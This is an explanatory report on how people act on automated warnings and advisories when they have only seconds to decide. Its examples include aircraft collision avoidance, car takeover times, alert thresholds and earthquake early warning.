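# Human decisions with automated warnings and advice when there are only seconds to act

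## What warning and advisory aids do, and the terms for relying on them

Warning and advisory aids are automatic devices that monitor for a hazard and alert a person when one seems close. Airliners have them to warn of collisions with other aircraft or the ground, and cars have them to warn of collisions with the vehicle ahead. They are also built into hospital patient monitors, prescribing software and airport baggage scanners. In most of these settings a person still decides what to do, often within seconds of the alert and with little chance to check it first. Psychologists and engineers who study these decisions give special meanings to several everyday words, including "reliance". An airline crew's encounter with another aircraft illustrates these meanings.

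### Two messages in an airliner cockpit

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them is on course to come dangerously close. Regulators call such systems ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system. A 2025 European Union rule requires TCAS or a newer system, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that have a maximum take-off mass above 5,700 kg or are approved to carry more than 19 passengers. The equipment works independently of air traffic control and takes no account of the controller's instructions or the autopilot's settings.

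Suppose one jet is cruising level and another is climbing towards it. The crew of the first jet hear "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol on their display becomes a solid amber circle. This traffic advisory typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. The crew look for the other aircraft and prepare for a second message, but they keep to their course. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, forbids pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Most traffic advisories lead to nothing further, and a crew that climbs or turns in response to one may create the conflict it wanted to avoid. The traffic display is also a poor guide for steering, because its bearings can be wrong by as much as 30 degrees. In an early simulator study,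 *Pilots' use of a traffic alert and collision-avoidance system (TCAS 2)*, crews nonetheless used the display to manoeuvre around aircraft they could not see, before TCAS had issued any instruction.

If the two jets keep converging, a resolution advisory follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. The crew hear an instruction such as "Climb, climb". On the vertical speed scale, a red band marks the rates to avoid and a green band marks the rates to fly. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts the climb within five seconds. If the other aircraft's movement defeats the manoeuvre, the advisory can reverse to "Descend, descend NOW", and the pilot then has two and a half seconds to start descending. When the crew hear "Clear of conflict", they return to the path that the controller had assigned.

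Pilots have very little discretion over a resolution advisory. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow it at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre the opposite way, because when both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew receives an upward advisory and the other a downward one. A pilot who goes the wrong way therefore flies towards an aircraft whose crew is obeying. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013) allows an exception that the British rule does not. A crew may decline the advisory if it definitely has the other aircraft in sight and can ensure separation, though the guidance warns that the aircraft in sight may not be the one that set off the advisory.

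Both TCAS messages are called advisories, but only the resolution advisory recommends an action. From here on, "alert" means a signal that something may be wrong, which leaves the choice of response to the person, and "advisory" means a recommendation of a specific action. A TCAS traffic advisory is therefore an alert.

### Four kinds of help

Alerts and advisories both leave the action to a person. Other aids act on their own, with or without first giving the person a chance to stop them.

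Forward collision warning in a car is an alert. It sounds a chime and flashes a light when the car is closing too fast on the one ahead, and the driver may brake, swerve or do nothing. A public defibrillator gives an advisory. It analyses the patient's heart rhythm and, in the common semi-automatic version, instructs the bystander to press the shock button if a shock is needed. The bystander needs no medical judgement, but the device delivers no shock until someone presses the button. After a hard fall, a smartwatch with fall detection sounds an alarm, starts a countdown and calls for help unless the wearer cancels. The countdown is a veto window, the time in which a person can stop an action that the machine will otherwise take. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not done enough to avoid it.

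Many products combine these. A car may sound a collision alert first and brake automatically a moment later. Some braking systems also release the brakes if the driver steers or accelerates hard. This formally gives the driver a veto, but few drivers could use it deliberately in the time available.

Airliners have moved along the same scale. On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the resolution advisory while the crew monitor the vertical speed, or the pilot can fly it by hand. According to EUROCONTROL, 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft were operating with this function in September 2021. Crews are not allowed to manoeuvre in response to the earlier traffic advisory, but a separate Airbus function does so automatically. It slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, to prevent a needless resolution advisory.

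The four kinds differ most when the person is busy or looking elsewhere. A driver who misses the chime gets no benefit from it, but if a watch wearer misses the countdown, the watch calls an ambulance whether or not one is needed, because doing nothing counts as consent under a veto arrangement.

### Hits, misses and the trouble with "false"

An aid that either sounds or stays silent has four possible outcomes. When there is danger, sounding is a hit and staying silent is a miss. When there is no danger, sounding is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct silence. These categories come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. If a designer sets a given aid to sound on weaker evidence, it will have fewer misses but more false alarms.

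Sorting real events into the four boxes requires a definition of danger, which can be technical. Under the ICAO standard that EUROCONTROL cites, a resolution advisory is a nuisance unless, without TCAS, the two aircraft would at some moment have been within 750 feet vertically and also within 2 nautical miles horizontally (1.2 miles at lower altitudes). Only an analysis of recorded data can settle that, and the crew cannot do one during the event. Often, nothing looks wrong to them. In more than two-thirds of European resolution advisories, the aircraft still had the separation that air traffic control requires when the advisory came. Many of those advisories may have been justified under the standard, but they can still feel false to the people involved, and that feeling carries over to the next encounter.

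Silence from TCAS also needs careful interpretation, because there can be a good deal of traffic nearby when it gives no alert. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. It issues no resolution advisory against an aircraft that does not report its altitude, or when its own aircraft is below about 1,000 feet above the ground. A ground-proximity warning also suppresses resolution advisories while it lasts and for ten seconds afterwards.

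### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system that people tend to group together as "trust". Compliance is following an alert or advisory when it comes, as when a driver brakes at a chime. Reliance is treating the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, as when a driver looks down at the navigation screen because there has been no chime.

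In principle, many false alarms should make people check before acting on an alert, and with good reason, because the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that turn out to be true) is low. Checking takes time, and people may eventually stop responding at all, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. Misses should leave trust in the alerts intact but make people doubt that silence means all is well, so they go back to watching the raw instruments and have less attention for everything else.

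*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge did this in half of the 80 scored trials. One group worked unaided. The others had a spoken alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and they knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The two faulty alarms were each right in 48 of the 80 trials.

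| Alarm | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Average time to answer a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 s |

Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, people responded as fast as they did to the perfect one. False alarms slowed responses by about 1.3 seconds, making them much slower than those of the unaided group, who took 0.91 seconds to detect comparable failures. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid still accepted 93% of its true alarms, but they responded late, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking the gauge first. When a pilot has five seconds to act, a delay of that size would matter even if every pilot eventually complied.

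The evidence for the other half of the theory was weaker. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so participants could have safely ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But while the aid was silent, their joystick tracking was worse than that of the group with the perfect alarm, a sign that they were still watching the gauge. False alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. One explanation the researchers offer is that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, and lead people to dismiss the aid as generally unreliable. Another is that this group was interrupted more often.

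I would not apply the exact times to a cockpit or a car, because the participants were students, the faulty alarms were wrong in two trials out of five, and everyone had at least 18 seconds to answer. But the asymmetry matters to anyone specifying an aid, since a designer who accepts extra false alarms to avoid misses may be hurting performance in two ways.

### Following an aid that is wrong

People can comply too little with an aid. EUROCONTROL reports that pilots sometimes ignore resolution advisories or fly the opposite way. People can also misuse an aid by relying on it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information from other sources. Complacency is too little monitoring, so the person does not look often enough to have any contrary information. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) treat the two as related causes of misuse, with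 lack of attention central to both, in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*.

Overreliance here means the resulting behaviour of following the aid when it is wrong. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the dose that the software proposes although the patient's chart rules it out. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the aid was silent, as when a driver does not brake for a cyclist whom the car's sensors failed to detect. Usage varies, and Drnec and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for misplaced trust in the aid's silence and "over-compliance" for uncritical acceptance of its suggestions.

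These terms all describe what people do, so they are safer to work with than statements about how much people trust the aid. Drnec and colleagues cite studies in which operators reported high trust and then switched to manual control, and others in which people with little trust in a poor aid still relied on it, particularly under heavy workload.

Automation bias is also not always a mistake. A pilot who follows "Descend, descend" against the controller's instruction and the view from the window is favouring an automated suggestion over contrary information, which fits the definition of automation bias, but the law requires it. EUROCONTROL justifies this on the grounds that a pilot has little chance, in the time available, of telling whether the aircraft in sight is the one that caused the advisory. Deference becomes overreliance only when the aid is wrong, so the relevant figure is how often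 the aid is wrong when it and the person disagree, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy.

### Where the shortage of time comes from

For closing aircraft and braking cars, speed and distance determine how much time there is to act. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, and no procedure will slow them down. Designers can gain time only by issuing the warning earlier, when the prediction is less certain and more of the alerts will be false.

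Workload or procedure, rather than an imminent collision, limits the time for some decisions. A baggage screener has a few seconds per image because there is a queue, and a supervisor could double that time by opening another lane. The same is true of a clinician clearing a list of prescribing alerts. An organisation that finds its staff accepting bad recommendations in these settings can therefore change the staffing before it changes the software.

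Some time limits are partly procedural and partly physical. Procedure allows pilots five seconds to respond to TCAS, and this limit falls within a physical one. The FAA guidance explains that the system can provide safe vertical separation only if the pilot starts to respond within that time.

People with minutes or hours to decide can consult a colleague, look up a patient's history or sleep on the matter. For some kinds of aid, especially recent ones, there are far more experiments on these slower decisions than on decisions made in seconds. Those experiments serve here only for comparison, because a person with five seconds has no time for such checks.

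## Working out how many seconds the person has

The person has only part of the time before a collision to decide and act. Sensors and software use some of it before the alert sounds. More time passes after the pilot or driver acts, because an aircraft or car takes time to change course or stop.

### Adding up the delays

Six delays separate the moment a hazard becomes detectable from the moment the response has worked:

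*sensing and computing + noticing + understanding + choosing + moving + the machine's own response*

The total has to fit into the time between detection and harm. Sensing and computing come before the alert, so they shorten the lead time, which is how long before the harm the aid gives its signal. The machine's own response comes after the person has finished. The person gets what is left, the time budget:

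*time budget = lead time − time used by the machine's response*

Suppose a driver hears a collision chime and looks up from the navigation screen (noticing). The driver sees that the lorry ahead has stopped (understanding), decides to brake rather than swerve (choosing), and shifts a foot to the brake pedal (moving). These stages overlap, since many drivers lift off the accelerator before they know why, and experimenters usually measure only the total. Treating the stages as separate terms still helps a designer, because different remedies shorten different stages. A louder chime shortens noticing, while an advisory such as "brake" shortens choosing. The machine's term may be close to zero where a procedure sets the limit, as in the seconds-long reviews of military targets that journalists have reported.

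Researchers who study automated driving use "time budget" to mean the interval between a request to take over and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. This report calls that interval the lead time. A "7-second budget" in their papers therefore includes the time the car needs to slow down or change lanes.

### Eight seconds of a TCAS climb

TCAS times its resolution advisories on the assumption that the pilot takes the full 5 seconds allowed to start the manoeuvre. According to a technical introduction to the system on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, the pilot is then assumed to accelerate at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. That rate is 25 feet per second. Since 0.25 g adds about 8 feet per second every second, an aircraft in level flight takes another 3.1 seconds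 to reach it. About 8 seconds after "Climb, climb", a pilot who has done everything correctly has only just reached the required climb rate and has gained about 40 feet.

The lead time is shorter at low altitude, where traffic is dense, because a longer one would produce too many unnecessary advisories. The table lists the thresholds. Its last two columns, calculated from the figures above, show the height a level aircraft would gain by the closest point with the standard 5-second reaction and with a 10-second one.

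| Altitude (feet) | Resolution advisory, seconds before closest point | Vertical separation sought (feet) | Height gained, 5 s reaction | Height gained, 10 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 15 | 300 | 210 | 85 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 20 | 300 | 335 | 210 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 25 | 350 | 460 | 335 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 30 | 400 | 585 | 460 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 35 | 600 | 710 | 585 |

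The aircraft rarely start at exactly the same height, and the other crew may be descending at the same time, so a height gain smaller than the separation sought can be enough. But five seconds of extra delay reduce the gain by 125 feet at any altitude. That is more than half of the gain in the lowest band and less than a fifth at cruising height.

Many pilots respond more slowly or weakly than the assumed pilot. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. One of its two scoring methods allowed for the 5-second reaction and the limited acceleration, so a pilot could count as following the advisory before reaching the full rate. By this method, 55% of crews were following the advisory eight seconds after it was issued, 31% were responding too weakly and 9% were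 not responding at all. For climb advisories, only 30% were following. Of 22 aircraft in level flight that received a climb advisory, 15 showed no response. The timing is approximate because the radar picture updated only every four seconds, and the study did not look into the pilots' reasons.

Simulator results had been more encouraging. In *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)*, Chappell, Billings and colleagues (1989) found that airline crews could respond within the time the TCAS logic allows. Those crews had trained on the system the previous afternoon and knew the experiment was about TCAS.

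The difference matters because engineers evaluate collision avoidance systems mainly by simulation, with an assumed pilot. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) objected that the usual simulations use the same pilot model for every encounter. They used about 81,000 US radar recordings to estimate how the chance of a response varies with circumstances. Simulations of dangerous encounters using those estimates suggested that the standard models can understate the collision risk.

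### A car at 30 metres per second

Road collisions leave less time. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary vehicle 90 metres ahead and immediately alert the driver. In this example, the driver does not steer, and the car slows at 7 m/s² as soon as the driver or an automatic system applies the brakes.

At constant speed the car would arrive in 3 seconds, which is the lead time. Its stopping distance is 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, so braking must begin within the first 26 metres. The car covers that distance in 0.86 seconds, which is the driver's time budget and less than a third of the lead time.

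Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 90 metres from an obstacle, and brakes at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 45 metres before braking and has 45 left, so the car hits the obstacle at √(30² − 2 × 7 × 45), or about 16 m/s (59 km/h). A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car in about 73 metres, with 17 to spare. Under steady braking a car loses more speed per metre the slower it is going, so a driver who brakes just a tenth of a second too late to stop in time still hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s.

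To stop in time, the driver with the 1.5-second reaction would need the alert at 109 metres, a lead time of 3.6 seconds. A driver who takes 3 seconds to react would need it at 154 metres. Automatic braking has the advantage in this calculation, but crash data are a better guide to how much of that advantage remains on real roads.

### Designing for the slow responder

Both calculations used a single reaction time, but people vary, so a designer has to decide whose reaction time to use. The mean is a poor choice because response times are right-skewed, with most people bunched at the fast end and a long tail of slow ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) stresses this skew in its review of 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation.

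In one of the experiments they list, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in dense traffic after an average of 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape for response times, one driver in 20 needs more than 5.7 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 7.1, which is longer than the 7 seconds the experiment gave them.

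A driver who takes over at the end of the seventh second also has no time left to steer around anything. In another experiment that Liang and colleagues discuss, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a set rate. If that held here, drivers would have to take over within 3 seconds, and only about 37% of them would manage it. Combining two experiments this way is crude, but it suggests that 7 seconds is too short for most of these drivers, even though it would seem long enough based on the mean takeover time.

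The slowest takeover times are also harder to measure than the average. Many takeover experiments have about 20 participants, too few to show how the slowest 1% respond, so any estimate has to come from an assumed curve like the one above. Yet the slowest are the people who crash, and *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

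The percentile of response times to design for depends on how severe the harm would be and how often the alert will sound. If one person in 100 is too slow and a fleet issues 10,000 genuine alerts a year, about 100 responses a year will come too late.

### How long drivers take to resume control

The largest body of measurements concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

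In direct comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' response time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, though few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was slower (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82), so a situation that slows the average driver needs a larger margin as well as a later deadline.

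Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Average takeover times were 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 in relaxed ones. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. When they have more time, people check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel. Tests that give drivers plenty of time therefore overstate how long they need, though very short limits can make drivers look more capable than they are. Sekadakis and Yannis's later *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, linked shorter takeover times with harsher braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes.

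The two meta-analyses disagree about the effects of urgency and traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with takeover times 36.7% longer, while Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them. Takeover times fell by 10.8% with each step up in traffic volume in the newer analysis, but in the older one drivers were slower when they had to take account of other vehicles. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues coded how soon the situation would become dangerous, but an "urgent" request could also mean one with an insistent sound or wording. Until someone resolves this, designers can't safely use a published percentage to adjust a measured time for urgency or traffic, and will have to test the situation itself.

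Experimenters recommend lead times of 5 to 15 seconds. Many studies use 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite work in which drivers given that long poorly understood the traffic around them. When the team subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended lead time in each study, about 6 seconds remained, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of a recommended lead time is therefore for what the driver does after taking over.

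One proposal is an adaptive lead time, equal to a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The car would have to predict how long each driver will need to take over, perhaps using a camera that tracks their eyes, and the evidence for such predictions is still developing. Giving everybody a long lead time also has a drawback, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

### Turning seconds into a probability of failure

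Reliability engineers express the slow tail as a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that nobody has responded after a given time. Hannaman and colleagues developed a well-known one, the Human Cognitive Reliability correlation, for nuclear control rooms in 1984. It compares the time available, *t*, with the crew's median response time, *T*:

*P(no response by t) = exp{ −[ (t/T − B) / A ]^C }*

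For well-practised actions the constants are A = 0.407, B = 0.7 and C = 1.2. The analyst first adjusts the median for the crew's experience, the stress and the quality of the controls.

In a standard example, a reactor's automatic shutdown has failed and the crew must shut it down by hand. The median time is 25 seconds, and a stress factor of 1.28 raises it to 32. The crew have 79 seconds, so *t/T* is 2.47, and the formula gives a failure probability of 0.0029.

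That figure is less precise than it looks. If the true median is 40 seconds, it rises to about 20 in 1,000. If the analyst decides that the crew are following a procedure rather than performing a practised skill, different constants apply (0.601, 0.6 and 0.9), and the original 32-second median gives about 62 in 1,000. The formula also leaves out crews who respond quickly but do the wrong thing. Its data came from nuclear simulators, where crews had tens of seconds, so there is little basis for using its constants in a cockpit or a car.

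A deeper objection is that the curve assumes that everyone would eventually respond. The European TCAS recordings suggest otherwise. Michalski and Drozdowski counted 35 crews who were not responding to a climb advisory after 8 seconds. Four seconds later, 13 of the advisories had ended and none of the other 22 crews had started to climb, while two of them had moved the wrong way and 20 were still not responding. The numbers are small and the interval is short, but these crews do not look merely slow. They may have seen the other aircraft and decided against climbing, or not taken in the advisory.

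A more cautious calculation keeps the two kinds of failure apart. If a fraction *q* of people will never respond and the rest follow a curve, then

*P(failure) = q + (1 − q) × P(too slow)*

A longer lead time reduces only the second term. If *q* is 10%, no lead time will bring failures below 10%.

### Surprise and several alarms at once

People in experiments usually know that something is going to happen. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control about 1 second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The same people took part in more than one condition in 92 of the 129 studies they reviewed, so many of the published times come from practised participants. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year has had no recent practice and isn't expecting a request, so may take longer.

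Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is an involuntary response to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud horn. The muscles tense, the heart rate jumps and attention goes to the source. Startle usually passes quickly, but it can delay the person's first movement. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. It can last until the person finds an explanation, and it mainly adds to the time they need to understand the situation. Average delays measured in a simulator are an uncertain guide to how long either reaction would delay a pilot in flight, because pilots in a simulator expect trouble.

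Crews also take longer to understand a problem when several alarms go off at once, because they must work out which one points to the cause. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX had assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. Multiple alarms undermined that assumption in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led the flight control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

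The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had checked its assumption in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots faced only one symptom. In the accidents, the fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB also faulted the FAA's guidance, which allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

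The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), these included changing alerts, procedures or training wherever pilots might not act as the manufacturer assumed, and reassessing most other passenger aircraft in the same way. The NTSB also recommended robust ways to validate such assumptions during certification.

In November 2020 the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again with revised software and new simulator training for pilots. The following month Congress passed a law requiring newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted two further versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety changes. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once per event. It also cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the control column alone,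 which gives them more time to work out what is wrong.

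## Deciding when the alert should sound

An earlier alert gives people more time to act but leads to more false alarms. Designers control this trade-off by setting the threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the aid alerts. The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms do compared with late or missed alerts. It also depends on how people react to false alarms, and the evidence on that is mixed.

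### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose an aid turns its sensor readings into a single danger score. Dangerous situations tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. Signal detection theory usually represents them as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The alert sounds when the score is above a threshold, so safe situations above it produce false alarms and dangerous situations below it are misses.

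Two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The hit rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the aid sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which it sounds. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted products on a screen into intact and faulty by the length of the bars in a picture. The better of two automated aids had a d′ of 2.6 and a threshold midway between the curves. The table shows that setting and two others, calculated for the same aid.

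| Threshold | Faulty products caught | Intact products rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 99% | 39% |
| Midway | 90% | 10% |
| Strict | 61% | 1% |

To reduce both errors at once, the designer has to raise d′ with better sensors or better software.

The person using the aid has a sensitivity and a threshold too. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance as how much a red cue lowered a student's own threshold for rejecting a product, and reliance as how much a green cue raised it.

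### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability of danger, given everything the aid has measured. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss is the extra loss when the aid stays silent in a real danger. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and sounding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA. The aid should therefore sound when

*p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA*

which rearranges to

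*p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)*

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the aid should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Many of its alerts will then come in situations that are almost certainly safe.

The probability of danger depends on both the sensor readings and how common the danger is. If danger is present in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the odds against it are 999 to 1 before the aid measures anything. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the aid should sound once its readings are about 10 times (999 ÷ 99) as likely in danger as in safety. A designer who moves the aid to a setting where the danger is ten times rarer should require evidence ten times as strong.

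The harm from each kind of error is harder to quantify than the formula makes it look. Somebody has to put the momentary irritation a false alarm may cause a driver on the same scale as the death a miss may cause. Wiczorek and Meyer describe the usual practice in safety-related workplaces as "fail-safe", meaning that designers set thresholds very low to avoid misses, and most of the alarms are false. Designers of some newer systems instead assign an explicit value to each harm and have a computer search for the best rule.

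### Giving up certainty to gain time

Evidence usually accumulates as a danger approaches, so the threshold for an alert also determines how much time people have to act. In earthquake early warning, seismometers near the start of the rupture pick up the first, weaker waves. Software then estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, predicts the shaking in nearby towns and alerts those where the predicted shaking exceeds a set level. The damaging waves spread at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so every extra ten seconds of checking adds about 35 kilometres to the radius within which the alert comes too late.

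ShakeAlert is the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake early warning system for the West Coast. When a magnitude-5.7 earthquake struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, the system issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the rupture began (ShakeAlert, 2024). At 3.5 kilometres per second, the damaging waves would have reached the city about two seconds after that message.

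Later magnitude estimates can be less accurate than earlier ones. In June 2026, ShakeAlert estimated the magnitude of an earthquake near Willits, California, at 5.7 after 5.5 seconds, 6.1 after 16.9 seconds and 5.8 after 31.4 seconds (ShakeAlert, 2026). The actual magnitude was 5.6, so the first estimate was the closest.

Very large earthquakes are different because the rupture is still growing when the first message goes out. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed recordings of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through an algorithm that ShakeAlert uses. For the magnitude-7.8 earthquake, the algorithm's first estimate came after 4.6 seconds and was only 5.6, and the estimate peaked at 6.7 eight seconds later. A distant town therefore gets its alert much sooner if the system acts on a forecast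 of weak shaking than if it waits for the estimate to grow enough to forecast strong shaking.

In the simulation, places with intensity 6 or more on the Mercalli scale, which measures shaking at a given location, had up to 20 seconds of warning, but only if the system alerted everyone with a predicted intensity of 3 or 4 (weak or light shaking). The calculation included the delay in delivering alerts to phones. That delay tends to grow with the number of recipients, so lowering the threshold adds slightly less warning time than it otherwise would.

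Better knowledge of the earthquake would not remove these errors. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that knows an earthquake's final size and position the instant it begins. Even then, actual shaking varies around the prediction by about a factor of two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage at 20% of the acceleration of gravity and gets an alert when the predicted shaking reaches that level. Among the simulated earthquakes that caused damage, triggered an alert or both, 63% were misses, 25% were correct alerts and 12% were false alerts. Misses were the most common outcome because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Only a tiny fraction of the earthquakes predicted to fall short of the damage level exceed it, but they still outnumber the earthquakes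 predicted to be damaging.

The remedy is to alert at a predicted level well below the one that does damage, if the user can tolerate the false alerts. The review *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* gives Minson and colleagues' measure of the benefit, the proportion of the total loss that alerts save:

*saving = [1 − (f + 1)/r] / (m + 1)*

Here *f* is the number of false alerts per correct alert, *m* is the number of misses per correct alert, and *r* is the damage that acting prevents divided by the cost of acting. The table applies the formula to the simulated results above and to a lower threshold with invented but plausible figures of four false alerts and 0.1 misses per correct alert.

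| Damage prevented ÷ cost of acting | Alert at the damage level | Alert well below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% saved | 23% lost |
| 10 | 24% saved | 45% saved |
| 100 | 28% saved | 86% saved |

A single public threshold cannot suit everyone, because someone who only has to get under a desk belongs in the bottom row, while a factory that has to halt a production line may belong in the top row.

### A false earthquake in Nevada

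At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, but no earthquake had occurred. The alert reached the public through the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. ShakeAlert (2025) predicted about 7 seconds of warning in Carson City and 12 seconds in Reno. Seven seconds is enough time to get under a table, but not to check first whether the alert is true.

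Preliminary analysis in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the error to five seismic stations. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a built-up area. The software's safeguards against such signals were not enough to prevent the error.

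One safeguard against false earthquake alerts is a minimum of four stations, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). This protects well against unrelated faults. If each station had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading in a given period, the chance of four particular stations all failing together would be one in a trillion. But if a single fault with the same one-in-a-thousand probability can corrupt three stations, only one more has to fail, and the chance rises to one in a million. Anyone who approves an aid that cross-checks several sensors should therefore ask what the sensors share, such as a power supply or a data link.

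Requiring six stations would have stopped this message, but it would also have delayed alerts for real earthquakes, especially where stations are sparse. In the Türkiye replay, the algorithm needed 10.4 seconds to gather data from four stations for the second large earthquake, compared with 4.6 seconds for the first. No one can check a message before it goes out, so staff on watch could only examine the data afterwards and withdraw the alert. A ShakeAlert team leader told KQED that this was the first "through and through false alert delivery". USGS is changing how the software handles false triggers while trying to preserve its speed.

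### When danger is rare

Many aids produce false alarms every day, mainly because danger is rare. Even a small error rate among safe encounters therefore produces more alerts than all the dangerous encounters together.

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, and an aid sounds in 99% of the dangerous encounters and 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 encounters, it gives 99 true alerts and 4,995 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 99 ÷ 5,094, or about 2%. For half of the alerts to be true, the aid could give only about 99 false alerts in 99,900 safe encounters, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

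The bell-curve model shows what that would take. The first three rows of the table describe the same aid, with a d′ of 3.97, at three different thresholds. The last row describes a better aid, with a d′ of 5.42.

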